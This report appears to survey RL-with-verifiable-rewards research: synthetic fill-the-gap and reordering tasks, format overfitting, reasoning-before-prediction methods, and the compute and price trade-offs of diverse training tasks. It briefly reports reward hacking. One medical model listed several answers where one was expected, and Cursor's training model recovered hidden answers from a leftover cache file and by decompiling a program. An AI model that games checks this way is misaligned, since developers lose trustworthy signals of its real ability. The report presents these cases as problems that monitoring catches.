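The main experiment began with a 4-billion-weight model that had trained for 333 steps on the older tasks, after which its progress stalled. The table compares further training on those tasks alone with training on both old and new tasks.

| Test | After 333 steps | 156 more steps, old tasks only | 270 more steps, new tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.65 | 70.36 | 73.83 |
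| Programming | 53.46 | 53.89 | 55.70 |
| Science | 64.39 | 62.87 | 66.79 |
| Following instructions | 76.11 | 76.24 | 76.39 |
| Puzzles | 80.10 | 81.06 | 81.28 |

Averaged over mathematics, programming and science, the model gained 2.27 points with the new tasks and lost 0.79 without them. These two runs also differ in length, but other comparisons are more closely matched. With about the same processor time, the 1.5-billion-weight model gained 2.71 points in mathematics with the new tasks and 0.63 without them. In science, it gained 3.48 with them and 0.13 without. A 4-billion-weight model trained from the start on both sets also did better after 200 steps than one trained only on the old set.

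Lu and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to logic puzzles, which the new tasks did not cover, but the evidence is weak. The puzzle score rose by 1.18 points with the new tasks and by 0.96 without them, and the old tasks already included logical reasoning. On one of the four puzzle groups, the model trained only on old tasks did slightly better.

A second set of 180,000 tasks came from web pages about computer security, a field with no public RLVR data. After 100 training steps on these tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three security tests rose from 74.6 to 79.0. Most of the gain came from one multiple-choice test, where the score rose by ten points, while scores on the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7. The model had practised multiple-choice questions about security, so the gain could come from practice with the subject, the format or both.

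### Medical and security text in several languages

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, applied the method to English medical and security documents to train models for other languages. They used a program to confirm that each hidden passage appeared word for word in the source, and gave every question nine options. This produced 207,048 security tasks and 158,714 medical ones. They then removed questions that a model always answered correctly and those that drew the shortest answers, which left between 44,000 and 50,000 tasks for each model.

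They presented the same questions in four ways: in English, in the target language, in both languages as separate questions, and in mixed forms. A mixed question might have a Korean passage with English options, or a passage that switches between the two languages. Each model had about 3 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy on tests in the target language.

| Test | Model | General tasks only | English added | Target language added | Both added separately | Mixed forms added |
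|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Korean | Qwen2.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Medicine, Korean | Llama 3.2 | 22.7 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 27.8 | 28.3 |
| Security, Korean | SmolLM3 | 50.2 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| Security, Swahili | SmolLM3 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Security, Hindi | SmolLM3 | 51.3 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Security, Japanese | SmolLM3 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

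Adding only English tasks raised scores by between zero and almost eight points. Mixed-language questions did best in every comparison, beating separate questions in both languages by half a point to six points. Since the facts and correct answers were the same, this gain must come from the form of the questions. In the Korean security tests, switching languages within the passage helped more than writing the options in a different language from the passage.

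Park and colleagues took 40% of their training prompts from a general collection of science problems, mathematics and instruction-following, and mixed them with these questions. They did this to keep the models from overfitting to the fill-the-gap format and losing the ability to write free answers, and they found that the mixture made training more stable. Their tests were also multiple-choice, so the accuracy figures do not measure how well the mixture protected free writing.

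### Overfitting to the format

Guo and colleagues measured one form of this overfitting. They trained versions of two models on the same exam questions with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options, then tested each version on all five forms. On average, models did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options, and worse as the numbers grew further apart. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.6 on ten-option questions after training on ten options, but 52.4 after training on two. That drop could be because training questions with fewer options are easier to guess correctly, but this cannot explain why models trained on more options than the test offered also did worse.

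The form of the answer also affects how well training transfers to open questions. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) compared models trained to give only the letter of an option with models trained to write out the answer. On free-answer questions, the first scored 41% and the second 51%, though the first did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model could not solve in their open form, rewrote them with four options, with ten options or as fill-in-the-blank questions, and trained the model on its own correct solutions. The model could then solve 11.1% of the original problems after training with four options, 15.5% with ten options and 18.9% with fill-in-the-blank questions.

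The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for text and images whose training turned multiple-choice problems into open questions, to make rewards harder to earn by shortcuts. Golden Goose instead creates multiple-choice problems. Training on multiple-choice problems can also improve answers to open questions, as *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports for medical questions. In that study, the model trained on open questions, not the one trained on multiple choice, found a shortcut by putting several answers in the space meant for one.

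Part of an apparent gain can also come from how the test software finds a model's answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compared models before and after RLVR on three multiple-choice tests outside their training subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with the tests' own software, but 4.0 points when a single program read the answers from before and after training. The other 82% of the original gain came from models learning to put the answer where the tests' software looked for it.

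### Restoring formulas and reordering steps

Golden Goose rewards the model for choosing among given options, but a program can also check some kinds of written reconstruction. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) makes two kinds of task from worked mathematical solutions, including proofs. In the first, the model restores hidden formulas or theorem names. The reward is the average score over a sample of the blanks. A program scores each blank by testing whether the restored formula is equivalent to the original, and otherwise by similarity of wording.

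In the second, the model puts shuffled steps back in order. The reward is

1 − (number of steps in the wrong position / number of steps)

If a solution has six steps and the model swaps the first two, the reward is 4/6, or 0.67. If the model instead moves the first step to the end and keeps the other five in sequence, all six steps are in the wrong position and the reward is zero. The rule is easy to compute but can give a lower reward for a small mistake than for a large one.

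Training had two stages, the first using only these rewards and the second using ordinary RLVR on 5,000 calculation problems with known answers. Averaged over two models and four tests, single-attempt accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher than after ordinary RLVR alone, an average relative gain of 9.86%. The largest relative gain, 36%, was a rise from 2.03% to 2.76% on a set of competition problems. The largest absolute gain was from 36.1% to 40.8% on an easier competition. With eight attempts per problem, the 3-billion-weight model did worse on one test than with ordinary RLVR alone (15.4% against 17.3%).

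The baseline had no equivalent of the first stage, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind. The second-stage problems had also appeared in the first stage, where the model saw most of each solution. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics, so it is unclear whether practice at restoring proofs helps in other subjects.

### Reasoning before predicting the text

Three methods from 2025 reward a model for predicting ordinary text after some reasoning, so no one has to write questions. They differ mainly in how they evaluate predictions.

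*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave a model the beginning of a text and asked it to reason and then predict what came next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. For example, the next word in the text after "Electric force grows with charge" is "size", so a model that answered "magnitude" would receive a reward of 0.

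They took a 14-billion-weight model that could already reason and trained it on 4,428 competition problems with solutions, using only the places where the next word was hard to guess. The trained model reached 45.1% accuracy on new text of this kind, compared with 41.6% for the original model when it predicted the next word directly. The original model reached only 3.3% when it had to reason first, so a large part of the training must have gone into learning how to do this unusual exercise.

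Although the training text was all mathematics, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question that covers many subjects, rose from 68.9 to 71.1. Scores rose by 2.5 points in law and 6.5 in business, but fell by 3 in economics. This is some evidence that the training helped in other subjects, but because it comes from a single test in one format, the model may only have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

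Exact matching works for single words but not for sentences, because one idea can be worded in many ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore used a second model as judge in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT). The model being trained has two tasks, predicting the next sentence from the text before it and restoring a hidden sentence from the text on both sides. It receives a reward of 1 if the judge finds that its prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the real text.

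An earlier version of the rule required a match with exactly one sentence and worked poorly. Some sentences in a solution hold a single formula and others a whole argument, so the model often predicted correct content that continued into later sentences and got no reward. Accepting any correct beginning gave steadier training, longer reasoning and better results on mathematics tests. The judge is still a model that can make mistakes, so the reward is not strictly one that a program can verify.

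For RLPT, Li and colleagues used text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions, with extra question-and-answer data for mathematics. They first gave a 4-billion-parameter model some instruction tuning because it could not attempt the task without it. RLPT then raised the model's score from 77.8 to 80.8 on MMLU and from 31.3 to 39.4 on graduate science questions. On competition mathematics, its score rose from 20.6 to 27.2, compared with 27.6 for a model trained with ordinary RLVR instead and 29.9 for one trained with both.

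One of their larger gains seems to come from the format of the model's answers. A 3-billion-weight model rose from 16.7% to 28.3% on the same graduate science questions. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a readable answer at first. Learning to give one would account for most of the rise.

The third method, RLP, needs neither an exact match nor a judge. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a piece of reasoning by how much it helps the model predict the next token of the text:

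reward = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that does no reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 0.10 to 0.25, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is −0.69. Every attempt therefore gets a graded score, whereas the exact-match rule gives only 1 or 0, and often gives 0 to every attempt in a group.

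RLP raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9. After identical instruction tuning and RLVR, the RLP model still scored higher, at 42.5 against 39.9. With the same amount of computation, RLP scored 46.0 in mathematics and 38.8 in science, compared with 36.7 and 34.4 for Reinforcement Pre-Training.

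RLP improved a 12-billion-weight model much more, from 42.8 to 61.3. After the same instruction tuning and RLVR, the model scored 68.1 with RLP and 65.3 without it, so ordinary later training also brings out most of the ability that RLP added at this size.

### One format or many kinds of task

Golden Goose has 0.7 million tasks if each hidden step counts as one. If a task is a rule linking inputs to correct outputs, it could have as few as one, since every question requires choosing the option that fits the gap. The right count is somewhere between these, because finding a missing chemical equation and finding a missing line of code require different knowledge, but the form of the input, the kind of answer and the check are always the same. Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem with masked words, where an enormous number of distinct tasks all exercised nearly the same skill.

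Hatamizadeh and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on this point because they changed the text but kept the method the same. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests for the 1.7-billion-weight model.

| Training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, same computation as RLP | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP on competition mathematics | 170 million | 41.4 |
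| RLP on mathematics and reasoning solutions | 170 million | 41.5 |
| RLP on reasoning questions from many subjects | 170 million | 43.4 |
| RLP on academic papers | 170 million | 41.7 |
| RLP on mathematics textbooks | 170 million | 41.6 |
| RLP on web questions and answers | 170 million | 42.1 |
| RLP on a mixture of pretraining text | 1 billion | 40.9 |

All seven RLP models gained between 6.7 and 9.2 points, so the choice of text changed the gain by at most 2.5 points. The mixture did worst despite having about six times as much text. This suggests that the models mostly learned one general skill, reasoning usefully before an answer, which almost any text can teach. Reasoning questions from many subjects did best, but by a small margin. The tests covered only mathematics and science, so they could have missed benefits in other subjects.

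The gains in mathematics and programming from Golden Goose suggest that models learned more than how to pick options, because those tests mostly ask for free answers or working code. However, the 1.5-billion-weight model's largest advantage was in science, where the test was multiple-choice.

A test that separates the two explanations would have to vary subject and format independently. For the law firm's model, a developer could make hidden-step questions from contracts only, or from contracts, chemistry, medicine and code. Each set would come in two versions, one with only multiple choice and one that also asks the model to restore formulas or clauses, reorder steps and predict sentences. The developer would train one model on each of the four versions, with the same number of tasks, attempts and training steps, and the same share of tasks that produce both successes and failures. The tests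 would cover legal and non-legal subjects that no model had trained on, in both familiar and new formats, and the same program would read every answer.

If the gains came from format, training on chemistry would improve scores on multiple-choice questions about contracts as much as training on contracts did, and neither would help with free-form answers. If the wider range of subjects mattered, the models trained on several subjects would do better on new subjects in every format. A further control could train models on the format without the reasoning, for example with questions whose missing text appears elsewhere in the passage, and any gain from this training could be subtracted.

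Existing studies contain parts of this design. Guo and colleagues changed the number of options for the same questions, Park and colleagues changed the language for the same facts, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues changed the text but kept the same reward. None crossed several subjects with several formats. Training on free-form answers would be the hardest part to build, since over 83% of Golden Goose's open-ended questions gave no training signal. The results in *Cog-DRIFT* suggest starting a model on an easier format and moving it to free-form answers once some of its attempts succeed.

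## What more diverse training tasks cost

When a developer puts contracts, chemistry, medicine and code into one training set, someone has to produce each task and the check that marks it, and the model needs computing time to work through the task. A wider mixture can also change how long the model must train before it learns a general method, and in some experiments it made training much shorter.

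### Computing cost at each stage

Researchers usually measure computing in arithmetic operations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the standard approximation for training:

operations ≈ 6 × P × T

P is the number of weights and T the number of tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. In pretraining, T is the amount of text, so a varied corpus costs no more to process than a uniform one of the same size. In instruction tuning,

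T = tasks × examples per task × tokens per example

A developer who doubles the number of tasks can therefore keep this cost level by halving the examples of each. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model also has to write each rollout before it can learn from it, which adds about two operations per weight for every token:

operations ≈ 8 × P × tasks × rollouts per task × tokens per rollout

Suppose a developer trains on 700,000 tasks, about as many as Golden Goose has, with 16 rollouts per task and 4,000 tokens per rollout. The model generates 700,000 × 16 × 4,000 = 44.8 billion tokens. The table compares this with other runs of the same model, taking pretraining on 15 trillion tokens as 100%. All the inputs are illustrative.

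| Stage | Inputs | Tokens | Operations relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion tokens of text | 15 trillion | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 3.7 million examples of 1,000 tokens | 3.7 billion | 0.02% |
| RL, short answers | 700,000 tasks, 16 rollouts of 4,000 tokens | 44.8 billion | 0.4% |
| RL, long agent tasks | 700,000 tasks, 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens | 22.4 trillion | 199% |

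Both RL runs have the same number of tasks, so the 500-fold difference comes entirely from the number and length of the rollouts. The figures for the long tasks come from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), which predicted that leading developers' rollouts would reach about half a million tokens within a year. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a coding model released in 2026, mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

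The formula leaves out some costs. Chips use less of their capacity when generating text one token at a time than when processing whole documents, so an operation costs more in RL than in pretraining. Running the checks also adds to the cost, especially when a second model acts as judge or simulated user. Huang and colleagues identify the price of calling real online services as a bottleneck for agents that use many tools. Some developers avoid this cost by training on a stored copy of a real database.

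Long rollouts also provide little feedback for the computing they use. If a task takes a million tokens and ends in a pass or a fail, the result provides at most one bit of information. On this basis, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that the information gained per operation is around a millionth of that in pretraining. A result provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% of the time. Models tend to have low success rates on tasks from unfamiliar fields, so the tasks that add the most variety may at first provide the least information for the computing they use.

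This estimate counts only the final result, but developers can get more training signal from a rollout. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake partway through a task, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

### The share of computing that goes to each stage

Instruction tuning used to take very little computing compared with pretraining. Google reported in 2022 that tuning the largest Flan-PaLM model on its 1,836 tasks took about 0.2% of the computing used for pretraining. RL also used relatively little at first. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that the reasoning stage of training typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, while the largest training runs of the time took more than 10²⁶. Epoch AI also forecast that year that reasoning training could catch up with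 the largest runs, perhaps within a year, if it kept growing tenfold every few months.

At least one company has since used more computing for post-training than went into pretraining the base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports this for a model whose RL was scaled up 20-fold from the previous version. For Composer 2.5, which started from the open model Kimi K2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page reports that 85% of the computing went into further pretraining and RL, though a company that starts from another developer's model has reason to concentrate on the later stages.

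The largest developers publish less about how they divide compute between training stages. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic released the company's pretraining loss over time, which leaves out RL. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took at most 10²⁶ operations, including RL, but this total is not broken down by stage.

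The shares above also exclude the experiments that lead up to a final training run, which would include trials of different task mixtures. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

Two papers calculate how a developer should divide compute between training stages, and they disagree about large budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which trained families of small models, suggests that extra pretraining is the better use of a small budget and that RL's share should grow with the total. In the simplified network of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL rises and then falls as the budget grows, and pretraining always gets the largest share. Neither paper treats the number or spread of tasks as a choice for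 the developer.

### Prices of tasks and environments

For hand-built RL tasks, production can cost more than computing. Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare software engineering tasks at $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a website copy at about $20,000. A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

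One copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, and SemiAnalysis notes that developers reuse the websites they buy when they train later models. The cost of variety therefore depends on whether it comes from new tasks or new environments, and on how realistic the environments are. If a company wants 1,000 tasks at $500 each and uses website copies at $20,000 each, the total is $520,000 with one environment and $700,000 with ten. With detailed copies at $300,000 each, the total is $800,000 with one and $3.5 million with ten. However, one researcher told Barber and Denain that many cheap copies are hastily written, full of bugs and useless for training.

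Even so, environments remain a small expense for the largest companies. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but that covers much more than environments.

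Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should pay more for each task because computing costs so much. They value computing at the $15 per million tokens that customers then paid for output from Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. A task with 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens costs

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

in each training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses it in five runs. Saving money on the task itself then makes little sense if a poor task wastes the computing. They also argue that, for a fixed sum, producing more tasks means that each one is worse and covers less ground.

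Erdil and colleagues work for Mechanize, which sells such environments, and the price customers pay for tokens includes a profit margin. If computing cost a tenth of that price, the lifetime figure would be $240, and the same reasoning would justify only a few hundred dollars per task. The reasoning also applies only to long rollouts. In the example with short answers, 16 rollouts of 4,000 tokens would cost 96 cents per task even at the Grok price, so a $200 task would be far out of proportion to the computing cost.

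Model-written tasks are much cheaper. If a model writes 3,000 tokens per hidden-step question at $15 per million tokens, 700,000 questions cost about $31,500. The same number of hand-built tasks at $200 each would cost $140 million. These figures are again illustrative and leave out the cost of discarding bad questions.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one type of task, a model removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Existing code and tests provide most of the material, but Cursor had to watch closely for shortcuts. In one case the model being trained worked out a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to recover missing information. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring but does not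 give the cost per task.

### How mixed tasks can shorten training

*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that small transformers trained from scratch needed less training when they learned a wider mixture of tasks. Such models often go through a plateau, a long early phase in which the loss barely falls, before they learn the task quickly. Training on more diverse tasks shortened this phase.

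The experiments used six kinds of task with inputs of ten numbers. Four were forms of regression. The other two were parity tasks, in which the inputs are all 1 or −1 and the output is the product of two or three of them. The model has to infer the positions of those inputs from examples. Every training step used 64 sequences, divided equally among the kinds of task, so a step took the same amount of computation however many kinds there were. The table gives the average number of steps before the model left the plateau on each kind.

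| Kinds trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two | Parity of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

A model trained on all six kinds of task together learned them within about 5,000 steps. Learning only the four regression kinds in separate runs took about 110,000 steps in total. The plateau also shrank when one kind made up half the mixture.

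A test with words gave a similar result. Each prompt contained five examples in which one of four words was the right answer, and the model had to infer the rule for selecting the word and apply it to a sixth set. Training on this task alone left the model on the plateau for over 180,000 steps. Mixing in an easier version with two words shortened the plateau to about 3,200 steps. Mixing in a task about word lengths also shortened it.

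Kim and colleagues attribute these results to structure that the tasks share. During the plateau, a model already recognises the kind of task but gives the best average answer for that kind, ignoring what the examples show about the particular rule. For example, in linear regression it predicts as if every hidden list were the average list. To leave the plateau, the model needs a procedure for working out the rule from the examples, and several kinds of task may need much the same procedure.

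Two experiments support this account. Kim and colleagues saved models just as they left the plateau on one kind of task, then trained them on another. These models left the second plateau sooner than models trained from scratch. The researchers also trained a simple network with 15 outputs that all depended on the same hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined the features in different ways than in similar ways. Varied combinations may help because they rule out weights that suit only one combination.

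The shared procedure is still unknown. Models that had first learned a lookup task requiring induction heads, the pattern-copying parts of a transformer, did not leave the other plateaus much sooner, although induction heads were an obvious candidate.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the variety of ordinary text may also make large language models easier to train, but they did not test this. Their models started with random weights, whereas a pretrained model can already use examples and is past any such plateau. Their result is therefore more relevant to pretraining than to instruction tuning or RL.

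### When more variety lengthens training

Kim and colleagues treat the training time for a mixture of tasks as the sum of the times for each task alone, with any shared learning counted only once. Suppose five kinds of task each take 10,000 steps alone. If they share nothing, the mixture should take about 50,000 steps. If 8,000 of each 10,000 steps go into a common procedure, the mixture should take 8,000 + 5 × 2,000 = 18,000 steps. In the experiments, mixing reduced training time by more than shared steps alone can explain, so Kim and colleagues think that it also makes the common part easier to learn.

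Mixing two tasks can also help the model learn only one of them. When Kim and colleagues mixed quadratic regression with a task about strings produced by random automata (simple machines that follow fixed rules), the regression plateau became shorter but the automata plateau did not. A developer using such a mixture would use compute on the regression sequences, but the model would not learn the harder automata task any sooner.

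Limited model capacity is another reason for longer training. Meng and colleagues' small models were much worse at addition after training on sixteen integer tasks than after training for equally long on eight, and FLAN's smaller models got worse at held-out tasks after tuning on dozens of datasets. The benefit of adding more tasks of a single kind can also take longer to appear. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, models took roughly twice as many steps to come closest to the generalising solution when the pool was four times as large.

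Environment builders seem to have reached a similar view from experience. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on shared skills. Following this advice reduces the cost of training, but a developer who follows it too closely would end up with many tasks but little diversity among them.

### The cost of nested training loops

Bansal and colleagues used meta-learning with nested loops on masked-word tasks. This method takes more computation per task than ordinary training. An ordinary training step calculates one gradient, which takes about six operations per weight for each token. A nested loop with K inner steps and one outer step calculates K + 1 gradients per task, or eight with the seven inner steps that Bansal and colleagues used.

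The full method takes more computation, because the outer step has to account for how a change to the starting weights would have altered every inner step. This adds a calculation for each inner step that takes roughly twice as much computation as a gradient, so seven inner steps take about as much as 7 + 1 + 7 × 2 = 22 gradients. Memory use also grows with K, because the computer has to store intermediate results from every inner step. Many developers leave out the extra calculation and accept a less accurate outer step.

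Developers can reduce the computation by limiting the inner loop to a small part of the network, as Africa and colleagues did when they updated only a classifier on top of the network. Training for in-context learning uses longer prompts but has no inner loop, so it computes only one gradient per prompt.

### Dividing a fixed budget

In RL, a developer with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between more tasks and more rollouts of each. The table shows how many tasks would produce at least one success, and so give a training signal, if the developer had the 44.8 billion tokens from the earlier example and the model succeeded in 2% of its attempts at every task. That is about the lowest success rate that people in the industry told Barber and Denain they would accept.

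| Rollouts per task | Tasks | Share with at least one success | Tasks with at least one success | Price of the tasks at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,400,000 | 15% | 209,000 | $280 million |
| 16 | 700,000 | 28% | 193,000 | $140 million |
| 64 | 175,000 | 73% | 127,000 | $35 million |

If a model writes the tasks for a few cents each, eight rollouts per task give the widest range of useful tasks for the same amount of compute. If people write them, 64 rollouts per task are much better value, giving 61% as many useful tasks for an eighth of the price. The table assumes each task's difficulty stays fixed throughout training, but tasks that are too hard at first can become useful later. Some developers therefore mix difficulties and retire a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

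Instruction tuning involves a choice between more tasks, more examples and a larger model. The error bound of Liu and colleagues cannot be used to choose between tasks and examples for language, because its constants are unknown there. The Super-NaturalInstructions experiments of Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between more tasks and a larger model. A model with 770 million weights tuned on 757 tasks roughly matched one with 3 billion weights tuned on 128. If both saw the same number of examples per task, tuning the smaller model took almost six times as many tokens but about a quarter of the computing per token, or about 1.5 times the computing in total. The smaller model also takes about a quarter of the computing to run afterwards. However, someone has to write the 629 extra tasks, and a larger model may be better in ways that this test did not measure.

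*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) compares a larger model, longer training, more rollouts and better feedback within the same computing budget. A larger model needs more computing per token, which leaves room for fewer updates or rollouts. A developer could also spend the money on letting the finished model reason for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculated from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL typically needs 10,000 times as much training compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when the model answers. Neither analysis separates the effect of adding new tasks from that of training longer on old ones.

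Experiments that vary the training tasks usually hold only part of the cost fixed, such as the training steps in FLAN and OPT-IML or the processor time in one Golden Goose comparison. This leaves out the cost of writing extra tasks. A full comparison would give each option the same total budget in money for computing and for writing and checking tasks, and would test the models on tasks that none of them had trained on.
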